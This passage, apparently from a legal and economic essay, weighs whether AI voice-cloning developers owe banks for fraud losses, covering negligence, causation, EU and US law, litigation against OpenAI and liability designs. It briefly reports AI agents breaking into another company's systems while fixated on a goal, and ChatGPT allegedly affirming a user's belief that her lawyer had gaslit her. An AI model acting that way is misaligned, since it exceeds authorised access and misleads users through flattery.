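where B is the cost of the precaution, P the probability of the harm without it and L the size of the loss. Suppose voice thefts made with one model cost banks $10 million a year, and a $2 million consent check would stop 30% of them. The check saves $3 million, so leaving it out is careless. But if two-thirds of the thieves it stopped simply switched to another tool, it would save only $1 million, and a reasonable developer could leave it out.

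The bank can cite competitors as evidence that a workable precaution existed, since two of the six voice-cloning products in the 2025 Consumer Reports test made unauthorised cloning harder. The developer can respond that the other four did not. Following common industry practice helps a defendant but doesn't decide the case. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court found tugboats unfit for sea because they had no working radios to receive storm warnings, although few owners supplied them.

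Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, thinks proving carelessness will be difficult while norms for reasonable AI safety are still emerging, according to Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*. He also thinks negligence law can push companies towards stronger testing, as it has in computer security. If he is right, the first plaintiffs will find it hardest to win, and later ones can cite whatever safety norms the industry has adopted by then.

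The developer's better argument may be that the bank was careless too. The bank kept using a check that journalists had publicly fooled, and it released $400,000 on a voice match alone. If a jury put 60% of the fault on the bank, the bank would recover $160,000 in a state that simply deducts the plaintiff's share. It would recover nothing in the many states that bar a plaintiff who bears most of the fault, or in the few that bar a plaintiff who bears any.

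### The thief in between

Courts once tended to hold that a deliberate crime, such as theft, ended anyone else's responsibility for the loss. They now usually ask whether the risk of that crime is what made the defendant's conduct careless. For example, a locksmith who gives a stranger the keys to a client's house can't avoid liability by blaming the burglar.

The bank's best precedent comes from the theft of card data from the retailer Target in late 2013. Banks that had replaced cards and absorbed fraudulent charges sued Target, which argued that hackers had caused the harm. Judge Paul Magnuson replied that Target had "played a key role in allowing the harm to occur", according to Business Insurance (2014). The banks alleged that Target had deliberately switched off security features that would have stopped the hackers, and Magnuson thought this allegation alone was enough for a negligence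 claim.

Target, however, held the card data and left its own system open, while the developer never held anything that belonged to the bank. The developer would rather be compared to gun makers. In *Hamilton v. Beretta* (2001), New York's highest court held that, in marketing and distributing handguns, gun makers owed no duty to people shot with illegally obtained ones.

The strength of that comparison depends on how the developer releases the model. A gun maker can't see how a gun is used after selling it, and neither can the developer of an open-weight model. A developer that runs the model on its own servers handles every request and could notice one account uploading thirty strangers' voices in a week. The bank would have its strongest case if the police had reported the thief's account in March and the developer had left it open until the theft in May.

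Developers are already defending suits over users' crimes. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that OpenAI has asked a Florida federal court to dismiss a suit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, arguing that it couldn't have known about the attack beforehand and had no duty to warn anyone. In November 2026 a man sued OpenAI, claiming that ChatGPT had drafted a plan to poison him, according to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Sued Over Claim That ChatGPT Drafted Lethal NC Poisoning Plan* (2026). Courts protect life and health more readily than money, so a bank could lose even if these plaintiffs won. If the plaintiffs lose because the user chose to commit the crime, a bank's chances look poor.

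### Which model made the voice?

The bank must also show that this developer's model produced the voice, which nobody has publicly shown in the big voice frauds. Civil courts require the plaintiff to prove that this is more likely than not. If five products could have made the recording and nothing distinguishes them, each has a 20% chance of being the source, so the bank loses against all five.

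Logs can help prove which model made a fake. When Dutch police caught the ABN AMRO fraudster, they found his ChatGPT conversations. A court can also order a company to search its records, but the bank has to know which company to ask, and must ask before the company deletes them. Proof is much easier if the developer marks its model's output. Negligence law therefore gives developers a reason not to mark output, since an unmarked fake is harder to trace to them.

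Courts have occasionally relaxed the rule. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), a woman sued over DES, a pregnancy drug her mother had taken that was later linked to cancer in daughters. Many companies had made the drug, and nobody could say whose pills her mother took. California's Supreme Court let her sue the makers of a substantial share of the drug and made each company liable in proportion to its market share, unless it could prove it hadn't supplied the pills. If a court did that here, a voice company with 20% of the market would pay $80,000 of the $400,000.

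New York's highest court refused to extend market-share liability to guns in *Hamilton*, partly because guns aren't identical and their makers didn't all create the same risk. Voice models also differ in quality and safeguards. For open-weight models, even calculating a market share would be hard, because people copy and modify the files without telling anyone.

Even if the logs were perfect, the developer could argue that the thief would otherwise have used another tool and stolen the same $400,000. The bank would reply that a defendant who caused a loss isn't excused because somebody else was ready to cause it. The bank's call recordings could support that reply. If they show the same thief failing the check with two other tools that week, this model probably made the difference.

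### Why losing only money is a problem

The last step is the hardest for the bank because courts generally compensate injury to people and damage to property, along with the financial consequences, but are wary of compensating pure economic loss. In the 1972 English case *Spartan Steel v Martin*, a contractor's workers cut a power cable and stopped a factory's furnace. The factory recovered for the metal spoiled in the furnace and the profit on it, but not for the profit on four further batches it would have made before the power came back, because that loss did not result from property damage.

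American courts have applied a similar rule to banks that sued retailers over stolen card numbers. In the Seventh Circuit's *Community Bank of Trenton v. Schnuck Markets* (2018), hackers had taken data from 79 of a grocery chain's 100 stores over about four months, exposing some 2.4 million cards. Four banks sued on behalf of others like them to recover the cost of customer refunds, staff time, lost fees and new cards, a total they put in the tens of millions of dollars. They also alleged that the chain waited 16 days after learning of the theft before announcing it, a period in which more than 300,000 cards may have been compromised.

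The Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court which had to predict how Illinois and Missouri judges would rule, rejected the banks' claims. The banks had no contract with Schnucks, but both sides belonged to the Visa and MasterCard networks, whose rules give banks some reimbursement after a theft. Under those rules, the networks had charged Schnucks more than $1.5 million, a cost it eventually shared with its card processor and bank. The court held that "what matters is not the details of the remedies but their existence" (quoted in CU Times, 2018). According to Morgan Lewis' *Seventh Circuit Decision Impacts Retailers Regarding Data Security Breach Damages and PIPA*, the court also found no common-law duty on retailers to safeguard personal information.

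Most of this reasoning doesn't apply to a suit against a developer, because no network of contracts links the developer to the bank whose verification system its model defeats, and no rulebook entitles the bank to reimbursement. The federal appeals courts for the First and Third Circuits agree with the Seventh, but their cases also involved card networks.

Two decisions went the other way. Target argued that the banks were "sophisticated parties" without close enough ties to it, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Rejects Target's Attempt to Dismiss Banks' Suit Over Data Breach* (2014). But Magnuson let the negligence claim proceed, and dismissed only a claim that Target had misled the banks by keeping quiet about its weaknesses. Courthouse News stresses that this preliminary ruling decided only whether the allegations would be enough if true. Target settled with the banks in 2015 for about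 $39 million, so no jury decided whether the allegations were true.

In 2013 the Fifth Circuit, applying New Jersey law, revived a suit by card-issuing banks against a payment processor. New Jersey lets a plaintiff recover pure economic loss if the defendant should have foreseen harm to that plaintiff or to an identifiable class that includes it. The rule comes from *People Express Airlines v. Consolidated Rail* (1985), in which an airline sued for the business it lost when a chemical leak at a rail yard forced it out of its terminal at Newark Airport.

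A bank would benefit from suing under New Jersey law if it can. It could point out that banks that confirm callers by voice are a fairly small class and that OpenAI once addressed its advice to them. The developer would answer that its tool could fool anybody who trusts a voice, including employers and grandparents, and that courts limit recovery for economic loss to prevent claims from so many people. It would add, correctly, that the bank could have protected itself through contracts with its voice vendor or insurer, but liability caps in vendors' contracts and low limits on fraud coverage leave much of the risk with the bank.

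Even a generous court would probably treat the two amounts separately. The bank had to refund the $400,000 that the thief stole, much as the banks that sued Target had to refund fraudulent charges. It spent the $3 million to prevent future thefts, which a court could easily call an ordinary cost of running a bank. If so, the bank could recover at best about an eighth of what the model cost it. A second bank that replaced its verification system after reading the news, before any thief had tried to get past it, would have an even weaker claim.

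### Is a model a defective product?

Under strict product liability, a manufacturer can owe compensation for a defective product even if it took care. But a plaintiff would first have to establish that an AI model is a product. According to Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 article in the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, no state court has clearly decided whether software is a product or a service. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida let product claims go ahead against the chatbot company Character.AI over a teenager's death, and the parties later settled.

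A bank would then need to prove a defect, but a voice feature that produces a convincing voice is working as its maker intended. The bank could call the missing consent check a design defect, or argue that the developer failed to warn. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Axios that courts can sometimes infer fault from circumstances alone, as when a self-driving car runs a red light. A cloned voice shows no such obvious malfunction, because a clone used to rob a bank sounds as good as one made for a patient who has lost her voice.

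Calo doubts that courts would hold AI makers strictly liable under current law, at least if judges see the technology as socially useful. In American law, the best-known basis for strict liability without a defective product is an abnormally dangerous activity, such as blasting. Courts weigh an activity's value to the community when they decide whether it qualifies, and general-purpose models have many legitimate users. Strict liability would be easier to justify for a tool sold only for impersonating people, but its maker would probably be harder to find and have less money.

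Pure economic loss is an obstacle in product cases too. American product liability law mainly covers injury to people and damage to property other than the product itself, and it leaves disappointed commercial expectations to contract law.

### Europe's new directive leaves stolen money out

The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI systems, as a product. It covers products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. Models already on sale stay under the old rules unless somebody changes them substantially. A claimant doesn't have to prove carelessness. Courts can order the company to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. If several companies are liable for the same damage, the victim can claim all of it from any one of them (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026, *Blaming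 the Machine, Billing the Victim*).

A bank can't use these rules, which would otherwise help it a good deal, because only natural persons can claim under the directive. It covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property that isn't used exclusively for professional purposes, and loss of data that isn't used professionally. According to its preamble, pure economic loss shouldn't by itself trigger liability.

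The exclusion therefore applies to consumers as well as businesses. If a woman sends €20,000 to a caller who has cloned her son's voice, she can't recover the money from the developer under the directive, though she might recover the cost of treating a psychological injury. The directive also excludes free and open-source software that isn't supplied commercially, which would include some open-weight models.

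Losers can still use each country's ordinary law. France's Civil Code requires anyone whose fault causes harm to repair it, and doesn't treat purely financial loss differently from other harm. Germany's code protects listed interests such as health and property, so a plaintiff who has lost only money generally must show that the defendant broke a protective law or acted deliberately and immorally. A bank with a choice of courts would therefore rather sue in Paris than in Frankfurt. In 2022 the European Commission proposed another directive that would have made fault by AI companies easier to prove, but it dropped the proposal in 2025.

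### Section 230 and terms of use

An American developer may claim immunity under Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, which prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that somebody else provided. The law protects a forum where a fraudster posts a cloned recording, but not anyone who was responsible, even in part, for creating the content. The bank would argue that the model created the recording. The developer would argue that its model was a neutral tool and that the thief supplied the words and the voice sample.

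Courts haven't settled which view is right. During a 2023 Supreme Court argument about YouTube, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that AI-generated content might fall outside the protection. The bank can also base its claim on the service's design. Stanford Law School's *Architectural Negligence* describes two verdicts from March 2026. A New Mexico case under a consumer-protection law led to $375 million in penalties against Meta over child safety, and a California jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in the design of their platforms and awarded $6 million. Both cases concerned harm to young users, not stolen money, but the California case shows that a jury may blame a service's design for harm.

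Terms of use give the developer limited protection. A ban on fraud binds the thief but not the bank, which never agreed to it. The developer can cite the ban as a sign that it took care, but Stanford Law School's *Designed to Cross* rejects that argument in a different dispute, calling a prohibition in the terms a disclaimer, not a design safeguard. If the bank also buys the developer's services, its own contract may limit what it can claim.

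### The FTC's proposal

The US Federal Trade Commission's (FTC) rule against impersonating businesses and government bodies took effect in April 2024 and lets the agency seek penalties and refunds. In February 2024, the FTC had proposed extending the rule to cover the impersonation of individuals, as well as suppliers who know, or have reason to know, that their goods or services will be used for unlawful impersonation.

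The words "reason to know" in the FTC's proposed rule would matter most to developers. Almost every voice company knows that some customers commit fraud, so if that general knowledge were enough, the rule would cover almost the whole industry. The FTC would therefore probably have to show something more specific, such as ignored complaints about an account. The proposal was still not final well into 2025. Even a final rule wouldn't let a bank sue, because only the FTC could enforce it. However, some state consumer-protection laws let private plaintiffs rely on what the FTC treats as unfair.

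### Nippon Life's suit against OpenAI

The American arm of the Japanese insurer Nippon Life is already trying to make a developer pay for costs that a user imposed on it. It sued OpenAI in a federal court in Illinois on 4 March 2026. In its complaint, Nippon Life (2026) says that it settled a disability claim in January 2024, paid, and received a permanent release. A year later the claimant wanted to reopen the case, and her lawyer told her that she couldn't. Nippon alleges that she then asked ChatGPT whether her lawyer had "gaslit" her, that ChatGPT agreed, and that she fired her lawyers and used the chatbot to produce more than 60 filings across two lawsuits (Kalish 2026, *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work*).

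This failure resembles that of the insurer's reviewers, who have too many claims to read. Unlike with a cloned voice, nobody pretended to be someone else. Preparing a motion used to take a lawyer's time or a lot of one's own, which kept most hopeless motions out of court. Nippon Life puts its costs at about $300,000, or roughly $5,000 a filing, while each filing cost its opponent very little. Kalish cites two studies that found AI-flagged writing in more than 18% of filings by people without lawyers.

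Nippon claims that OpenAI induced the claimant to break the settlement, helped her abuse the court process, and practised law without a licence. It wants $300,000 in actual damages and $10 million in punitive damages, about 33 times as much. The Supreme Court has said that few punitive awards above nine times the actual damages will survive.

The first two claims avoid two of the obstacles in the bank's case. They cover purely financial loss, because the law has long protected contracts against deliberate interference, and Nippon knows which model was involved. But Nippon must prove knowledge or intent, and the Supreme Court has been strict about that when plaintiffs accuse companies of aiding another's wrong. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the Court held under an anti-terrorism law that platforms hadn't knowingly assisted an attack merely because they knew the group behind it used their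 services.

OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that ChatGPT predicts words and can't have the knowledge or intent that the claims require. According to Kalish, Nippon replies that the defendant is OpenAI and not ChatGPT, that a company is responsible for its tool, and that OpenAI learned of the conversations through its own monitoring. Nippon has also noted that OpenAI described AI agents that broke into another company's systems as "hyperfocused" on a goal. Kalish thinks OpenAI's position is inconsistent, because the company also praises ChatGPT's help to people without lawyers. Canadian Lawyer's *Nippon Life Insurance Company of America sues OpenAI* reports that OpenAI told Reuters the complaint "lacks any merit whatsoever".

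The court hadn't ruled on the motion by early October 2026. According to the complaint, OpenAI banned tailored legal advice in its terms on 29 October 2025, after most of the filings the complaint describes. But Stanford Law School dates the ban a year earlier, which would mean it was already in force when the claimant first used ChatGPT.

The monitoring argument would matter most to banks. If a court held that scanning conversations for misuse means a company knows what every user says, a developer could become liable for a fraud planned in a chat that no employee read. Such a ruling would also give developers a reason not to monitor. A narrower ruling, that a company knows only what its reviewers have seen, would discourage monitoring less but would still discourage human review. The claim about practising law without a licence has no equivalent for a bank, and Kalish notes that Nippon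 didn't use the 1917 Illinois law aimed at corporations.

### How mock jurors divided the blame

If a case got past the judge, jurors would have to divide the fault. Nguyen and colleagues tested how people do that in an experiment. In the first scenario, a fan uses an influencer's videos to make several fake recordings of her crying that she has been kidnapped. He makes one with a general-purpose AI tool and the others with traditional voice-cloning software, and posts them on a forum. A scammer plays one to her husband, who sends $100,000 without calling her. The police never find the scammer and can't tell which recording he used. The couple sue the fan and the AI company.

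The researchers recruited 199 Americans online and gave each two of four scenarios. The other three scenarios concerned a weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript and deleted business data. Participants first divided the fault between the victim, the company, the user and the AI system. They then learned that an AI system can't legally bear fault, and divided it again between the victim, the company and the user. After learning how their percentages would turn into money, they could revise the percentages.

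About 36% of participants put some fault on the AI system itself in at least one scenario. Only 15.6% of answers did so in the kidnapping scenario, compared with nearly 40% in the leaked manuscript scenario, where the company had clearly contributed to the harm. When participants could no longer blame the AI, they often didn't shift its share of the fault to the company. In 71 of the 97 answers that had blamed the AI, at least part of that share went to the victim or the user. This count may overstate the shift, since some people scaled up everyone's percentage. After allowing for this, Nguyen and colleagues still found a shift away from the company in 26 of 95 answers.

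In the kidnapping scenario, the researchers told participants that there was no evidence that the AI tool had made the recording played to the husband. In the group for which they report this figure, 44 of 52 second-round answers (85%) assigned the AI company no fault. These answers suggest that people take proof of causation seriously, but they aren't evidence of what jurors would do if logs linked the recording to the company's model.

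The researchers propose making careless developers and users of generative AI jointly and severally liable, so the victim can collect the whole award from either of them. Suppose jurors put 20% of the fault for a $100,000 loss on the couple, 1% on the company and 79% on the fan, who has no money. The company would pay $80,000 under the proposal, compared with $1,000 under ordinary proportional rules. Jurors didn't seem to exploit such rules. Learning about one, or about a rule that bars a careless victim from recovering, raised the share of answers on the victim's side of the threshold by only 3.9 percentage points. However, the proposal doesn't help a victim when jurors assign the company no fault.

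Unlike a real jury, the participants worked alone from a paragraph of facts and heard no lawyers. They also judged a frightened husband, and a bank might get less sympathy. The paper cites earlier research finding that jurors hold corporations to a higher standard than individuals, which could hurt a bank that ignored warnings as much as it hurts the developer.

### Ramakrishnan's case for a wider duty

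Ramakrishnan, who teaches law at Yale, defends negligence against the many scholars who would replace it with stricter rules. Negligence is the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers today, and it can cover cases that product liability may miss, such as open releases, stolen model files and the careless supply of a dangerous model that isn't defective. It also accounts for a model's benefits to others. A developer earns only part of the value its model creates, so if it had to pay for every harm, it might withhold features that do more good than damage. Voice cloning is a good example of such a feature because it can do so much for people who have lost their speech.

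Ramakrishnan admits that negligence law has gaps, and the most important one for fraud victims is economic loss. If a developer's carelessness leads its AI sales agent to cheat a customer, the customer has no negligence claim under existing law, because the developer had no duty to guard against purely financial loss. Ramakrishnan calls this a remedial black hole and argues that courts should recognise a duty to take care not to release AI agents whose actions would be torts or crimes if a person performed them, and that when a model behaves like a criminal, the victim should be able to reach a jury without further proof that the developer was careless.

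That would help our bank less than it seems to. A voice tool that reads out a thief's script doesn't do anything much like fraud, just as a printer doesn't commit forgery. If the thief instead told an AI agent to ring the bank, pretend to be the customer and answer the security questions, the agent's own conduct would look like a crime, and the proposed duty might apply. The developer's liability would depend on whether the thief or the AI conducted the call, even though the bank would lose $400,000 either way.

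Ramakrishnan offers an alternative that would do more for banks. Courts could require developers to take care not to cause economic loss through a model that fails to meet the clear safety expectations of consumers or third parties. A bank might say it expects a mainstream service not to copy a stranger's voice without consent. It is debatable whether that expectation is clear, since popular products have done this for years.

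Ramakrishnan also warns that liability discourages developers from investigating and disclosing new risks, because whatever they find can become evidence against them. If a developer tests its new model against common voice checks and finds that it beats them, the test results prove that the developer foresaw the harm. A developer that never ran the test can say it didn't know, although a court might find the failure to test careless in itself. Ramakrishnan concludes that regulation before release, with outside experts checking developers' work, is urgently needed alongside the courts.

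### What legislatures are doing

Several new American laws and bills deal with AI companies' liability, but few address fraud. Ramakrishnan lists the main ones:

| Measure | Status | What it would do for a bank robbed with a cloned voice |
|---|---|---|
| AI-LEAD Act, US Senate | bill, introduced 2025 | would create a federal right to sue AI developers on product-liability principles |
| California AB 316 | law | stops defendants from arguing that the AI acted autonomously, which isn't the defence a developer would use here |
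| California and New York laws on frontier models | law | require safety plans and incident reports, which a plaintiff might use as evidence |
| California SB 243 | law | lets people sue companion-chatbot operators over certain injuries, so no help |
| Michigan SB 760 and Florida SB 482 | bills | concern minors who use companion chatbots, so no help |

Colorado's 2026 replacement for its AI Act divides fault between developers and deployers, but only in discrimination cases. Congress had passed no general liability law for AI by August, when a plaintiffs' lawyer complained to Axios of "complete political gridlock". Some proposals would instead give legal protection, known as a safe harbour, to developers that follow set safety practices.

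A 2007 Minnesota law on payment cards may be a better model for banks. It requires retailers that keep card security data for too long to reimburse banks for the cost of a breach, including new cards. The banks suing Target relied on it as well as on negligence, and Magnuson let both claims go ahead. Because the law specifies who owes whom and for which costs, a bank doesn't have to persuade a judge that it can recover economic losses. A similar law for voice models could require developers that offer voice cloning without a consent check to reimburse banks. Such a law would still need a way to show whose model made the voice. That was easier with cards, because stolen numbers could be traced to the shops where customers had used them.

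## Who should pay, on economic grounds?

A law like Minnesota's specifies who owes whom, but a legislature drafting one for voice models would first have to decide who should pay. Economists usually recommend dividing the losses in whatever way keeps the total cost lowest. Harvard's *Legal Theory*, a teaching page on law and economics, describes that total as the cost of injuries plus the cost of precautions against them. For a verification system, that means fraud losses plus the cost of better checks and safeguards. Fraud losses count even though stolen money changes hands and isn't destroyed, because thieves spend time and money getting it and hardly anybody thinks the law should count their gains as a benefit.

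### If bargaining were free

The economist Ronald Coase argued in *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960) that if people could bargain at no cost, legal liability wouldn't affect how they used their resources. In one of his examples, a rancher's cattle trample a neighbour's crops. The two would settle on whichever arrangement was cheapest overall, such as a fence or a smaller herd, whether or not the law made the rancher pay for the damage, and the law would affect only how much money each of them ended up with.

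Suppose a developer's new voice feature will cost one bank $10 million in expected fraud. The bank can replace its voice check for $3 million, which removes 80% of the loss. The developer can add a safeguard for $1 million, which removes 20% of whatever loss remains. If only the bank acts, the total cost is $5 million, including $2 million of remaining fraud. Adding the safeguard would cost $1 million and prevent only $0.4 million more fraud, raising the total to $5.6 million.

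If the law leaves the loss with the bank, the bank replaces its verification check. If the law makes the developer pay, the bank has no reason to replace the check, and the developer faces a bill of $9 million even with its safeguard. But the developer could pay the bank $3 million to replace the check, then cover the remaining $2 million of fraud itself. Either way, the bank replaces its check, nobody buys the safeguard, and the total cost is $5 million.

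Coase knew that bargaining is rarely free, and much of his article is about what to do when it isn't. A developer can't negotiate with everyone its model might harm, because most of them don't know that they will be harmed. The ABN AMRO fraudster, for example, used identity documents from people who thought they were applying for a flat. Paying developers to be careful would also encourage them to threaten to be careless.

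Banks are the most likely exception, since they are few and have trade associations. If 100 banks would each gain $400,000 from a $1 million safeguard, they could buy it for $10,000 each. However, each bank would benefit even if only the others paid. The association would also need a new deal with every developer for every model, while the developer is still keeping its plans secret.

### One safeguard, a hundred banks

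The number of banks matters because each bank has to buy its own replacement, while the developer pays for its safeguard once. The table gives the total cost, including the fraud that continues.

| Precautions taken | One bank | 100 banks | 100 banks, when the safeguard removes only 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $10m | $1,000m | $1,000m |
| Safeguard only | $9m | $801m | $981m |
| Replacement only | $5m | $500m | $500m |
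| Both | $5.6m | $461m | $497m |

Replacing the checks at 100 banks costs $300 million and leaves $200 million of fraud. Adding the safeguard costs $1 million and prevents $40 million of that fraud, so doing both is cheapest. The safeguard saves more than it costs with as few as three banks.

The last column assumes that thieves can switch to open-weight models of similar quality, which cuts the safeguard's effect from 20% to 2%. The safeguard then prevents $4 million of fraud, which is still worth the $1 million cost, but it would need at least 25 banks to break even. The answer would also change if the safeguard cost more than $4 million, which it easily could once we count the inconvenience to honest users, such as people rebuilding a voice lost to illness.

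### Two parties who can both take care

Guido Calabresi argued that the law should place a loss on the "cheapest cost avoider", the party that can avoid it at the lowest cost. In *Toward a Test for Strict Liability in Torts*, Calabresi and Hirschoff (1972) proposed that courts ask who is best placed to compare the cost of accidents with the cost of avoiding them, and to act on the answer, instead of working out the right precaution themselves. A bank knows its fraud losses and can estimate what a new check would cost, while the developer knows what its model can do and when it will be released. If only one of them must bear the loss, it should be the bank, because its precaution saves far more than the developer's.

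But choosing only one costs more than necessary here. Shavell (1980), in *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, analysed accidents that both sides can help prevent, and compared liability rules by what they lead each side to do. The next table makes the same comparison for the 100 banks, with the 20% safeguard and no side deals.

| Who bears the fraud losses | Precautions taken | Banks pay | Developer pays | Total |
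|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banks | replacement only | $500m | $0 | $500m |
| Developer | safeguard only | $0 | $801m | $801m |
| Banks, unless the developer left out the safeguard | both | $460m | $1m | $461m |
| Developer, but only for banks that replaced their check | both | $300m | $161m | $461m |
| Half each | both | $380m | $81m | $461m |

Making the developer pay for everything is the worst rule in the table, because banks that get full compensation keep their broken checks. Three other rules produce the cheapest outcome and differ only in who pays. Both sides take their precautions as long as the developer bears between 2.5% and about 53% of the losses, so the split doesn't have to be equal. When the safeguard removes only 2%, the range is 25% to about 62%.

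Shavell also argues that harm depends on how much people do something, as well as how carefully they do it. A careful driver who drives more causes more accidents, and a careful developer that releases more features thieves can use causes more fraud. If a developer pays nothing once it has added the safeguard, it will release a voice feature that earns it $2 million, even though the release costs the banks $460 million. If it must compensate banks that have upgraded, it will release the feature only if the feature earns more than $161 million. Even then, it ignores the $300 million that the banks spent on new checks.

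That doesn't mean the developer should pay the full $461 million. Users may gain much more from the feature than they pay for it, and if a rival would release the same thing a month later, stopping this release would save the banks very little. Shavell showed that no liability rule leads both those who cause harm and those who suffer it to choose the right amount of activity.

### Leave the cost with the firm that chose the check

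A bank decides how much money a caller can move after a voice match, and it can lower that limit at any time without asking anyone. That control is a reason for the bank to bear the loss. Jack Solowey of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, defends a similar position in The Regulatory Review's *AI Providers Should Not Be Liable for Users’ Securities Violations*. He opposed the FAIRR Act, a US Senate bill that would have made AI providers liable when people used their tools to break securities law, unless the providers had taken reasonable steps to prevent it.

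Solowey argues that a brokerage has a compliance team that knows how the firm uses a model, whereas the provider would have to guard against every possible violation by every user. Even a private individual can usually buy legal advice about one known activity for less than those safeguards would cost. He grants that always holding the provider liable would make cases simpler to decide. But plaintiffs would then sue the rich, well-known provider, and the people who broke the law would often pay nothing.

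Solowey's argument applies better to a bank's choice of check than to the fraud itself. He is writing about users who could obey the law if they took legal advice, but someone who clones a customer's voice to steal won't seek it. His conclusion also holds for banks only if they bear the losses from fraud that their checks miss, as British banks now partly do under the refund rules.

A volunteer running a forum also chose its CAPTCHA, but may not be able to afford anything better.

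### Charge the company that earns the revenue

A developer profits from the feature and decides when to release it. One safeguard from the developer protects every bank, along with grandparents and small firms that have no verification system to replace. The developer can also spread the cost across its customers. If it had 100 million paying customers, the $161 million in the table would come to $1.61 each.

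The developer may also be the only party involved in the fraud that the victims can find. *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2026) discusses a 2005 model by Hay and Spier of products whose users harm other people. If users can afford to pay for the harm, the law can hold them fully liable. If they can't, making the manufacturer cover the shortfall may be worthwhile. When the user is a thief who is never caught, the shortfall is the whole loss.

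This argument is weaker for fraud. Making a manufacturer liable raises the product's price, which discourages buyers who found it barely worthwhile. A subscription that costs $2 more will put off some honest customers but not a thief who expects to steal $400,000. To reduce fraud, liability would have to make the developer vet or close accounts, not just charge more.

Solowey quotes the economist Tyler Cowen's view that AI providers would probably go bankrupt if they were fully liable for everything their models produce. That is a good objection to making developers pay for every kind of harm, but a weaker objection to making them pay a share of the losses from one kind of fraud. But if a company gives its model files away, even a modest share could exceed what the model earns.

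### A safe harbour for developers that meet a standard

In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the policy researcher Dean Ball proposes protecting developers from lawsuits in return for precautions. The government would license private bodies to certify developers that volunteer and meet a heightened standard of care. Nobody could sue a certified developer in tort over its customers' misuse of its models, unless the developer had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. The private body would audit the developer every year and could withdraw the protection.

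Ball compares developers to telephone companies, which victims can't sue when someone defrauds them by phone. That comparison is weaker now that Singapore makes telecoms firms pay for some phishing losses if they fail in their duties. The plan is meant to reduce fraud, among other harms, and Ball's list of possible safeguards includes monitoring for illicit requests. He notes that developers of open-weight models often can't do that.

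The effect on our 100 banks would depend on what the certifier required. If its standard included the safeguard, the total would be $461 million, with the developer paying $1 million. If the certifier focused mostly on cyberattacks and weapons, the developer could be certified without the safeguard, and the total would be $500 million with no prospect of a successful lawsuit. Certifiers would compete for developers' business, which would give them some reason to leave out requirements that developers dislike.

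Ball answers that the government could revoke a lax certifier's licence, which would end the protection of every developer it had certified. Critics reply that the certifier would lose only future fees. They want each certifier to deposit money that could be forfeited and paid to victims.

They also want the protection to stop above a fixed amount of damage. Ball had suggested this as an option, giving $500 million of property damage as an example. The Fideuram fraud was less than a quarter of that, so a threshold this high would matter to banks only if the law added up all the thefts committed with one model.

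Banks would give up little under Ball's plan, because they would probably lose a suit against a developer anyway. For the same reason, the fear of being sued over fraud gives developers little incentive to volunteer.

### Pool the cost

If nobody can show which model made a fake, the law could charge developers as a group. Ben Gil Friedman, then a law student, proposes something close to this in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (2025). If one leading AI company caused a catastrophe and couldn't pay for all of it, the others would have to cover the rest. He borrows the idea from American state funds through which insurers pay the policyholders of an insolvent competitor. Each company's share would reflect its riskiness, estimated from factors such as computing power, model size and AI revenue, so the companies would have a reason to monitor one another and share safety tools.

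A company might take more risks if it knew that its rivals would pay. Friedman would limit this by making the others contribute only after the responsible company had run out of money, or by treating their payments as loans that it must repay. He also accepts that his scheme does little if courts rarely find companies liable, which is the case with fraud. The $160 million of fraud that remains in our example wouldn't use up a leading developer's money either, so a defrauded bank would get nothing from the scheme as designed, which is meant for disasters.

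For ordinary fraud, a yearly levy on developers would fit better. It could pay into a fund for banks and victims, and nobody would have to trace a recording to a model. But a levy could weaken developers' incentive to take care. Suppose five developers of equal size share the $200 million of fraud that remains after the banks have replaced their checks. If one developer's safeguard prevents $40 million of it, that developer's bill falls by $8 million, much more than the safeguard costs. If thieves can switch to open-weight models and the safeguard prevents only $4 million, the developer saves $0.8 million, which is less than the safeguard costs. It would then skip a precaution worth taking overall, unless the levy offered a discount for it.

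The fund would also have to refuse to compensate banks that kept using a broken check, for the same reason that full compensation did so badly in the table. It would collect little from developers that give their models away, so companies that charge for their models would pay for thefts committed with other developers' free ones.

### The 2015 card-chip rule

American card payments are a precedent for moving losses onto whoever hasn't upgraded. Criminals could copy the magnetic stripe on a card, and the bank that issued the card generally bore the loss when someone used the counterfeit in a shop. Chips are very hard to copy because they produce a new code for each payment, but they work only if the bank issues a chip card and the shop has a chip reader.

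In 2011 and 2012 the card networks announced that from 1 October 2015 the shop would bear the loss from a counterfeit card if the bank had issued a chip card and the shop couldn't read chips. If both or neither had upgraded, the bank would still pay. Cooper and Zywicki point out in *Chips, PINs, and the Law and Economics of Payment Card Fraud* that no government ordered this.

Chip payments rose quickly, from under 5% of in-person card payments in 2015 to nearly 90% in 2022 (Hayashi, 2025, *Did Card-Present Fraud Rates Decline in the United States After the Migration*). Visa (2019) reported that by March 2019 counterfeit fraud had fallen 87% at shops that had upgraded and 62% across all American shops. Visa helped design the rule and had an interest in its success.

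The costs quickly moved as intended. Hayashi, Markiewicz and Minhas (2018) found in *The Initial Effects of EMV Migration on Chargebacks in the United States* that shops' fraud losses on in-person signature payments rose sixfold in the first year. EMV is the chip standard. Shops lost more than 9 cents per $100 on magnetic-stripe payments and about 0.02 cents per $100 on chip payments, so they had a strong reason to upgrade. But some small and medium-sized shops had already bought chip readers and were still waiting for the certification needed to use them, so they paid for counterfeits through no fault of their own. Visa later gave shops some relief, for example by no longer charging them for counterfeit payments under $25.

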